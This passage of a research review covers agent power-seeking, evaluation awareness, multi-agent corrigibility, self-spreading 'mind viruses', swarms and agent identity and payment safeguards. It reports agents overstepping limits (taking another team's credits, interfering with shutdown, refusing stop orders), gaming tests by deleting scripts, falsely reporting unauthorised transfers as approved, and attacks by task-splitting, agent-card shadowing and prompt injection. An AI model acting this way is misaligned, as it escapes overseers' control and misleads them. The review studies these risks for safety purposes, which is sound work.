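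According to Carlsmith, earlier writers could ignore most of these quantities because they imagined a superintelligent AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent has little reason to fear failure and can choose a method it doesn't mind using. This resembles Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power. For weaker agents, the details matter. But Carlsmith warns that many AIs could together put humanity in a similar position, whether they coordinate or act independently.

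The conditions also show two ways to make agents safer. Developers can change an agent's objectives, and they or others can change its options, for example by making misconduct less likely to succeed. Protocol safeguards mostly change an agent's options.

### Seven tasks with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied some of these incentives experimentally. They gave ten models seven tasks in simulated computer workspaces. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt did not mention but the agent could discover from the files and tools.

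In one task, which is almost the same as Ana's, the agent has to submit a job before a deadline and can use a higher-priority account that nobody assigned to it. In other tasks, the agent can take cloud credits from another team's budget, override the controls that pause a software rollout for maintenance, or interfere with the shutdown of the machine it is working on. A program checked the state of the workspace after each run, so the main score did not depend on the model's stated reasons.

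Every model did every task in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents used the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked version, and the others follow from the differences it reports:

| Version | Rule on the shortcut | Shortcut used, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 |
| Agent is under observation | Forbidden | 6 |
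| Policy is vague | Unclear | 14 |
| Success is critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | Forbidden | 3 |
| Shortcut is allowed | Permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut is allowed but useless | Permitted | 1 |
| Official route is blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% therefore combines different kinds of cases. In 18 of the 86, the rules allowed the shortcut, so the agent did not exceed its authority. In the four versions with a clear ban and an open official route, agents broke the rule in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%.

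Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, much more than any other change. The inequality predicts such an increase when the legitimate option loses most of its value. Usefulness also mattered, since agents almost never used a permitted shortcut that didn't help. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. The blocked version always left a working shortcut available, so the size of the effect may be specific to these tasks.

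Most of the cases also came from a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. They used the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models. Three tasks produced 73 of the cases, and the task that resembles Ana's was not one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut in 168 runs each, but this doesn't show that they never would. A model with a true rate of 1.8% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 168 independent runs without using one.

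Most agents seem, from the logs, to have resorted to the shortcut when they got stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits. When GLM-5.1 could not cover a budget shortfall, it took 500 credits from another team and reported that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

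Some final reports were false. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. But the researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

They also repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. The models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that the route was blocked. The sample is small, but it suggests that giving an agent a way to report a problem can work about as well as repeating the prohibition.

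### Agents as system administrators

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models broad access to a Linux machine and looked for anything they did beyond what the task required. For instance, an agent told to secure remote logins might add its own key so that it could always get back in. Each model did the same ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs. The conditions were a baseline, a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for cheating, and the threat and warning together.

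Another AI model read the logs and flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40, or 1.4%. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, partly because it could see the names of later tasks and began work on them without being asked. The average score was 0.87% for acquiring resources and 2.38% for unauthorised changes to the machine. The categories overlap and don't add up to the overall rate.

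The corrected figures do not account for any cases the AI judge missed. Reviewers agreed with the judge on every unflagged task they checked, but they checked only a sample of the 2,749. If the judge should have flagged 1% of those tasks, there would be about 27 more cases and the overall rate would be 2.4%. The researchers also instructed the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. When they told a model to acquire privileges, the judge flagged every run, but this shows only that it can recognise blatant cases.

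Agents misbehaved more on harder tasks. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer. This fits the finding that agents took shortcuts when the official route failed. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% at baseline, a difference of about seven cases in 700 tasks.

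Two other kinds of misconduct, which Azarm and colleagues did not count as power-seeking, were more common in some models. One was cheating on the tests. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with a task for 15 turns, and GPT-5 mini built a fake database program that gave the answers the test expected.

The other was refusing to stop. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert that included an agreed code and told the agent to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. If continuing to operate against orders counts as power-seeking, then power-seeking was not rare in these models. But the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, and Claude took them for attempts to trick it. An agent that obeyed anyone who quoted the right code would be easy to hijack. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message instead, which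 the test had no way to provide.

Hopman and colleagues (March 2026) also tested for self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Hopman's team found low base rates, which were highly sensitive to short prompt additions encouraging the agent to act with more agency. Hopman's team measured covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so its rates can't be compared directly with those for open rule-breaking. The result is still a reason to treat a low rate as a property of a model and its prompt together, and anyone who deploys the model can change the prompt.

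### Whether reinforcement learning produces the behaviour

Much of agents' recent progress comes from reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks. If this training also made models seek power, the danger would grow along with their abilities.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such an effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released saved versions from throughout its training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 written scenarios. GPT-4o judged whether, in each answer, the model reasoned about actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

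| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The decline that followed is more convincing because it continued through every later version tested. The rate also fell in a model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% after training on the example answers to 22.4% at the end, though the researchers did not test the versions in between.

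This is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but it is far from showing that the training makes agents safe. The models only wrote about what they would do and had no chance to act. Some prompts came close to asking for bad behaviour, including one that invited the model to list steps that people might not notice. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers overall, and on 55% at the peak. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, so if the model learned to reason at greater length, fewer of its later answers would have reached a plan.

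Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources. Agents that train on long tasks with real tools might have more reason to do so, because extra computing time could help them earn the reward.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher for misaligned motives, including power-seeking, when set to reason before answering. This is less reassuring than the OLMo-3 result but doesn't contradict it, because it compares two ways of running a model rather than two stages of its training.

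They also scored 13 models on misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. A model therefore counts as dangerous only if all three are present, just as Carlsmith's conditions must all hold. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models caused harm undetected in 400 simulated cases. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting what a model will do in a given situation.

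### Agents that recognise a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, where the model mentions a test in its reasoning or output without being asked, from prompted awareness, where it can tell tests from real use when asked. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a well-informed model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

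Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made their tasks ordinary for this reason. They found clear mentions of a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and the agent used the shortcut in one of those. In another of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing "an alignment test".

But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that this may make counts of such mentions unreliable. Testers also often can't count every mention. For many of the models tested in *Propensity Inference* (2026), they could see only summaries of the reasoning, or none of it.

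The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. Both results can be true, because what a model says about a test may not reliably show what it has recognised. The second result is more relevant to the low rates of misbehaviour found in tests, since the researchers changed the awareness itself. It suggests that at least some tests underestimate how often models misbehave.

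Tests can also overstate how readily a model misbehaves. A model in an obviously fictional story may play the villain because the story seems to call for one. Testing models on ordinary tasks reduces both problems, but it leaves out the high-stakes situations that worry people most.

### Instructions that leave room for interpretation

An agent that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it. In earlier experiments, models often sabotaged their own shutdown while solving simple maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes much of this sabotage to ambiguous instructions. In their own experiment, a vague policy raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14.

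Ambiguity makes it harder to tell what an agent was trying to do, but the harm can be the same. If Ana's agent wrongly believed that members of the laboratory shared their quotas, Ben's jobs would still not run. Unclear instructions are likely to be common in an open ecosystem, where an agent may receive rules from its principal, a marketplace and another company's agent without anyone having compared those rules. Removing all ambiguity from a test therefore shows the model's motives more clearly, but makes the test less accurate at estimating how often the model will overstep in use.

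### What a rate of 1% means for thousands of agents

Suppose 5,000 agents each do one task, and each has a 1% chance of taking something it shouldn't. The expected number of cases is 50, and at least one is almost certain. Even with 100 agents, the chance of at least one case is 63%. If each of the 5,000 agents did ten such tasks a day, the expected number would be 500 cases a day.

Fifty cases may not matter much. Most cases in the experiments were small, such as moving credits between teams, and an owner who keeps seeing a few of them can investigate and correct the cause. The calculation gives only the number of incidents, and the damage depends on what the agents can access.

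If the agents act independently, the number of cases will nearly always be between 30 and 70. The average is 50, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7.

But agents are often copies of the same model, and Carlsmith notes that copies are highly correlated in whether they are aligned. In an extreme case, every copy behaves well in 99 situations out of 100 and every copy misbehaves in the remaining one. The rate is still 1% and the average number of cases is still 50, but if all 5,000 agents face the same situation, either none of them or all of them will misbehave.

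Much weaker correlation also matters. If any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

where p is now the chance that an agent misbehaves. With 5,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, it rises from 7 to about 50. A day with 150 cases would be almost impossible if the agents were independent. With this correlation, it would be only two standard deviations above the average.

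The experiments give good reason to expect correlation, since misconduct clustered in certain models and situations. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 repeat runs of the same few blocked tasks. For models like these, the average rate of misconduct depends mainly on how often the test includes the situations that trigger it.

Real events can put many agents in such a situation at once. Suppose the 5,000 agents all rely on one cloud service, and the official way to request more capacity stops working. If the rates from *Instrumental Choices* carried over, the expected number of agents breaking the rules would rise from about 95 to about 880, even though the agents themselves had not changed.

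## The view that groups acquire aims their members lack

The 5,000 agents that start breaking rules when a cloud service fails may be unconnected. Each has the same flaw, and the total damage is the sum of the damage each one does. Some researchers think that adding up individual failures misses the worst cases, because a group of agents can do things that nobody would predict from testing its members. There is fairly good evidence that groups can have abilities their members lack, or lose safety properties their members have. The evidence is much weaker for the strongest claim, that a group can have an aim of its own.

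### Safe agents, unsafe combinations

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with its safeguards disabled. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time at producing the vulnerable code the researchers wanted, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time when the researchers split the work between them. Anderson describes a similar method in a real attack by the hacking group GTG-1002, which got a spying campaign past Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude break it into harmless-looking tasks and then giving these to other Claude agents.

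In both cases, people supplied the aim. Hammond and colleagues count the pairing of models as mere accumulation and reserve the term *emergent agency* for abilities or goals that exist only at the level of the group. Their example is a termite colony. A single termite can't build a mound, and it may not be useful to think of it as trying to. But anyone who assumes that the colony has this goal will predict its behaviour well, and Hammond and colleagues consider that enough to say that the colony has the goal. This test avoids arguments about what a colony really wants, but it is easy to meet, since a group can have a "goal" in this sense even if nothing in it represents that goal.

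Hammond and colleagues give the hypothetical example of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, yet together the bots push users' political views in one direction. The researchers also suggest that agents might come to rely on one another so heavily that the group protects its own survival, even if no member would do so alone. They call the whole discussion "necessarily quite speculative" and in early 2025 knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models.

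Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or even reverse their preferences, and that the effect does not change in proportion to group size. This is a more modest effect than acquiring new aims, but it means that a test of one or ten agents may not predict how a thousand will behave.

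### Pressures that no agent controls

A group of agents can also produce a result that none of their principals wanted. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which four agents arrange medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on a plan that delivers the aid but leaves out the people who need it most.

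Carichon and colleagues conclude that developers can't align an agent once and assume that it will stay aligned. An agent has to balance other agents' objectives, its user's preferences and broader human values, and that balance shifts as agents negotiate and learn from one another. Theirs is a position paper that relies heavily on research about human groups, so it gives reasons to look for this effect but little evidence of how large it is. In the earthquake example, the agents would disagree even if each served its principal perfectly, because the principals themselves disagree.

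Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, had earlier made a more general argument about outcomes that no single agent drives. For example, when a group of friends is walking to a restaurant and one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people take the lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* because it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

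In Critch's main scenario, companies adopt software to manage their staff because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks are bypassed or automate themselves, because competition keeps removing whatever is slower. If this is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, and it would be better to reduce the competitive pressure.

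An obvious objection is that software that really served its owners would stop producing once they stopped benefiting, so the scenario may only work if the individual systems are misaligned in the ordinary way. One answer is that the owners gradually give up control themselves. Every board would like its software to ask before making big decisions, but asking slows the company down, so each board tells its software to ask less often for as long as its rivals do the same. The software follows instructions throughout, yet every board ends up with less control than it wanted. This seems plausible, but it is a failure of bargaining among people and doesn't require the agents to have any aims as a group.

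Competition may also change which agents exist. Developers and users keep some agents and discard others, which Hammond and colleagues say adds a selection pressure to the effects of training. Choosing agents for how well they do relative to others may favour aggressive or deceptive ones. The outcome isn't fixed, though. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues report, each new generation of agents could inherit the strategies of the most successful agents before it. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined.

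### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents can itself fail to be corrigible.

They build on a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as the alternatives, since the person would approve good actions and block bad ones. But people do make mistakes, and a number β measures how many. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of the action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues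 show that waiting is its best choice exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent therefore waits when it is unsure of itself but not when it is confident. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each have to choose without seeing what the other does. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would do worse by waiting.

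The simplest case is in an earlier version of the paper, where Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system receives these payoffs:

| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Wait** | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| **Switch off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is best (5 against 4), so each system is individually corrigible. Waiting is also best if the other system waits (6 against 4), but if the other acts, acting is better (3 against 2). So there are two equilibria. Either both systems wait and get 6 each, or both ignore their governments and get 3 each.

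Which outcome the two systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let q be the chance that the other system acts rather than waits. Acting is worth 4 − q on average and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so a system should act only if q is above 2/3. With these payoffs, two systems that trust each other moderately will both wait. A protocol that let each system verify that the other was waiting would remove the problem.

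The result does not depend on the two countries being rivals, because the general theorem assumes that both agents and the person they work for receive the same payoff. The agents differ only in their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for some beliefs and some ways of combining the values of the two actions, each agent is individually corrigible, but both agents waiting is not the only equilibrium.

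The problem can't arise if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then changes an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever that agent does, so it has the same reasons to wait as before. Otherwise, an agent that expects the other to act has to consider what its own action would add. Suppose the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both happen. An agent with a μ of 0.4 would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action adds 0.55 on average, so it acts without asking.

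In another of their examples, both agents waiting isn't an equilibrium. Each of two agents controls an advertising campaign for the same company and expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%, and their joint value is the average weighted by those shares. If both agents wait for the marketing manager to decide, they expect 0.39 and 0.40. But an agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. The first agent expects 0.41 if it launches at once, so it does. The second then launches too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting. That leaves the first expecting −0.10, and each agent now expects less than if both had waited.

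The example does not depend on the belief of 0.48, though that number looks chosen to fall just under the limit of 0.5. By the paper's formula, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each values its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's at the corresponding negative amount.

The model leaves out communication, learning and sequential moves, each of which could make the problem better or worse. It also assumes that corrigible agents wait for approval because they expect a higher payoff from waiting. An agent that had learned to wait regardless of payoffs would do so whatever other agents were present. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on uncertainty alone to keep agents under control. It shows that a group can lose a safety property, which is different from gaining an aim its members lack.

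### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model can fail together without interacting, because they meet the same situation. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models to reduce this risk, but they note that few developers can afford to train the most advanced ones. Different models could also fail in the same way if their training data overlaps or includes text that other models wrote.

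Anderson argues that correlation between agents should change which kinds of misalignment people worry about. Many accounts of catastrophe involve an AI that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. But a model that behaves well almost everywhere can also be dangerous if it goes wrong in a setting where thousands of copies work, such as an AI company's codebase. A single trigger could then affect all of them at once. A developer could show that its model has no lasting hidden goal without ruling this out. Anderson accepts that agents failing together are less dangerous than agents plotting together.

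Correlation also weakens monitoring. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of situations and a monitor misses one case in ten. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, 0.1% of situations end in undetected misbehaviour. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and fails in the same situations, all of the misbehaviour could go undetected, which is the full 1%. Anderson therefore recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agent, ideally from a different family.

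### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

A group can develop a shared aim only if the aim spreads among its members. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested how easily this happens. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. They created mind viruses by having a language model write many versions of a prompt, keeping those that spread best and repeating the process.

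In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One of them started with the virus in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else, and could only message the others. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. A love of whales spread among agents running on either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The view that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents dropped their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the idea alive, and some discussed "purging" agents that had not converted. But agents sent commands over the network in service of the idea in only 1 of 20 trials.

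Spreading through a large population is harder, because the idea has to survive being passed on many times. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, keeping only their files. If a meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the number of infected agents grows when each one meets more than 1/p others. Viruses that told agents to perform an action, such as running an unknown install script, succeeded 55% of the time when the spreading agent stored them in a file that fed into its system prompt, so two meetings per agent would be enough for growth. When the agent stored them in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, so growth would take about six meetings per agent. Most of the failures with ordinary files happened because the agent never brought the subject up.

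Ideologies usually changed as agents passed them along. A call for AI rights turned into a vague practice of treating other minds as real, and a claim about American dominance became a remark about the computer system the agents were running on. The researchers also found versions that survived up to ten steps largely intact, mostly because they included instructions to copy the text word for word.

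Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas, or "viruses", to an agent's instructions stopped almost all transmission, even when the researchers bred new viruses specifically to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the virus. Having a task also reduced transmission, mainly because it distracted agents from passing the idea on. The same breeding method produced no successful virus on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the researchers found no very successful ones on the real site.

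Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They tested short conversations between agents with little else to do, and did not search hard for the most infectious viruses. Later work is also less reassuring about the remedy. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could pass misaligned goals to later agents through memory, and that using Claude Opus to audit the memory cut the rate only from 71% to 34%. Deleting the memory still left a rate of 11%, because agents passed the goals on through other files. A warning about other agents' messages may be less effective against notes that an agent believes are its own.

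### Formation, drift and selection

Anderson goes further and argues that *swarms*, large groups of agents that coordinate with or without permission, will tend to be more ambitious than their members. Anderson divides the argument into three mechanisms and says its core loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of indirect takeover by swarms.

*Formation* concerns which agents start swarms. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and recruit others. Anderson expects this effect to strengthen as agents improve, because they will then get stuck only on the most ambitious goals.

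This is the most convincing of the three, but it may not be enough to make most swarms ambitious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals and get stuck 60% of the time, while the others get stuck 10% of the time. Then 30 ambitious agents and 95 ordinary ones will look for help. Ambitious agents make up 5% of the swarm and 24% of those looking for help, but about three in four potential recruiters still have ordinary goals. Agents also get stuck for reasons unrelated to ambition, such as a blocked official route. In the OpenAI incident, the agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, as Anderson's account predicts, but they were stuck on a cybersecurity test.

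*Drift* concerns what happens inside a swarm. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, agents with more ambitious goals have more reason to influence others, so ambitious goals should spread. Anderson calls this step more speculative and concedes that the OpenAI swarm did not drift, since its goal never went beyond getting the answers to its test. The experiments on mind viruses also gave evidence against drift, because harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and ideas often became milder as agents retold them. But the researchers wrote those ideas themselves, and Anderson suspects that ideas arising in a real swarm would be hard to imitate.

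*Selection* occurs when a company shuts down some swarms, on purpose or by accident. Those that remain will tend to be more persistent and better hidden. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the message board its agents were using, and the agents eventually set it up again. Accounts of such events may also enter the training data of later models and make swarms more likely to form, although Anderson does not expect one incident to have a large effect.

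Anderson then infers that persistent swarms will be more ambitious. This is the weakest step in the argument, since a swarm can be very persistent about something trivial. In the chains of agents, one virus kept infecting new agents just as often after its ideology had faded, because the instruction to pass it on survived.

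## Safeguards by identity, delegated authority and spending limits

Both single agents and swarms need accounts, money and permissions, whatever their aims. Some researchers and companies therefore want to limit what agents can obtain, without first finding out their aims. An agent would have to prove whom it works for and show signed permission for each action, and others would turn it away if it could not.

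### Six reasons to trust an unknown agent

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the reasons one agent might have for trusting another into six kinds:

| Kind of trust | What the other side relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, and the credential may outlast the agent's good behaviour |
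| **Claim** | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| **Proof** | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did or what code it ran | It can be expensive, and a harmful action can come with a valid proof |
| **Stake** | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misconduct |
| **Reputation** | Ratings from earlier dealings | Ratings can be false, and they come after the harm |
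| **Constraint** | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The limits may have gaps, and they make the agent less useful |

Of the six trust models, only constraint can work against a hostile agent that nobody has noticed. A deposit deters only an agent that cares about losing it, and a credential may be out of date. Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it.

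Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind of safeguard is enough. An agent that only reads public information could be trusted on its own claims, while one that moves large sums should have to provide much stronger evidence. They base this conclusion on a comparison of designs and did not measure how well any of them works. Of the protocols they compare, A2A relies mostly on claims and constraints, and AP2 on credentials, signatures and constraints. ERC-8004 adds ratings, deposits and proofs of execution.

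### A signed agent card

An A2A agent card is a small public file at a standard address on the operator's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, it must contain the agent's name, description, version, skills, technical capabilities, and input and output formats, along with at least one address where others can reach the agent. The provider's organisation and a signature are optional, so a valid card can leave out who runs the agent.

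Suppose Ana's agent needs another agent to check its statistics. It downloads a candidate's card, its language model reads the description, and it sends Ana's data to the address on the card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on this process. In *shadowing*, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the data goes to the attacker. In *context poisoning*, the attacker hides a prompt injection in the card's description.

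A signature protects the card in three steps:

1. The publisher rewrites the card in a standard order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same string of characters.
2. The publisher signs that string with a private key and attaches the signature, along with a pointer to the matching public key.
3. Ana's agent rewrites the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the address, the check fails.

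A successful check shows that whoever holds the key signed exactly this card, but not who that is. An attacker can sign a fake card with its own key, and the check will succeed unless Ana's agent already knows which key belongs to the real statistics service. A signature also doesn't protect against hidden instructions that the publisher wrote. Ghumare says that a signature establishes the card's integrity and that identity must be decided separately. This is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, which advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification".

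Developers also have to turn the protection on. In the agent-building toolkit AG2, signing cards and checking their signatures are both optional. AG2's *Card signing* explains that a client accepts a card if at least one of its signatures is valid, which lets an operator change keys without interrupting service. This rule also lets someone who steals the old key keep signing acceptable cards until clients stop trusting that key.

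Signed cards could make it harder for an agent to gain access by posing as another one. They don't limit how much money an agent controls, how many copies of it exist or how long it keeps running, and a hundred copies of a misbehaving agent could all have valid cards. The protection against impostors works only if clients check signatures and get the right keys, and A2A has no standard registry that could supply those keys.

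A2A also leaves the rest of access control to others. According to Red Hat's *How to enhance Agent2Agent security* (2025), an agent obtains its login credentials through a process outside A2A and attaches them to each web request. A2A's designers treated agents as ordinary business applications so that companies could keep using their existing identity systems. This is sensible for an insurer that runs all its own agents, but unrelated parties in an open ecosystem share no identity system.

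### An identity with an owner

When an agent's jobs use up another user's quota, the agent's name in the log doesn't help that user much, because they need to know who is responsible for the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should be more than a name or digital wallet address. It should link the agent's operator, service address, model or software version, permitted payments and tasks, and evidence of its past behaviour.

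With such a record, Ben could complain to Ana's laboratory, and the cluster could see that nobody had permitted the agent to use his account. If many copies had the same flaw, the cluster could use the recorded model version to suspend every agent running it, without waiting for each one to misbehave. But the operator normally supplies this information and could replace the model without updating the record. Hu and Rong recommend reassessing an agent whenever its model or owner changes, which requires someone to find out about the change.

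Tying agents' identities to their owners could also limit the number of copies. If an issuer allows each owner ten agents, an eleventh copy can't get an identity of its own. It could use another copy's key, but the two would then share any spending limit attached to that key. The limit on copies fails if services deal with agents that have no identity, or if one person can register as many owners.

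Both limits depend on an issuer that checks who the owner is. In SAGA, a research system, a central provider does this and also enforces rules on what agents may do. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) considers this approach strong within a single administrative domain, but objects that it requires a trusted party, which a wider network may not have.

Proposals for open networks are at an early stage. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) combines a cryptographic identity with a portable signed credential and a trust score based on the agent's behaviour. The IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026) defines standard documents for the creation of one agent by another, for permissions that cross organisations and for audit logs. A standard record of which agent created which would make copies easier to trace. Both texts are individual drafts, not internet standards.

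Owners may have good reasons not to attach their names to everything their agents do. Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms for low-stakes activities and require a legal entity, or a pseudonym that still allows people to seek redress, for higher-stakes ones. They argue that nobody can trace harm or put it right without a verified identity, although having one doesn't make an agent trustworthy.

### Buying sneakers with nobody watching

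AP2 has the most detailed limits of the protocols considered here. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The aim is to make purchases safe enough even when they are made by an unsafe agent.

The main tool is the *mandate*, a signed record of what the user has authorised. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a *closed* mandate approves one particular purchase. There is one pair for the goods and another for the payment. When the user will not be present for the purchase, the process works as follows:

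1. The agent drafts open mandates that describe what it may buy and how much it may pay.
2. The user reads and approves them on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.
3. The agent finds the goods. The merchant signs the contents of the shopping cart, and the agent signs closed mandates for that exact cart.
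4. The user's digital wallet, or another company that holds the payment details, checks the payment against the user's conditions and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the goods, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.

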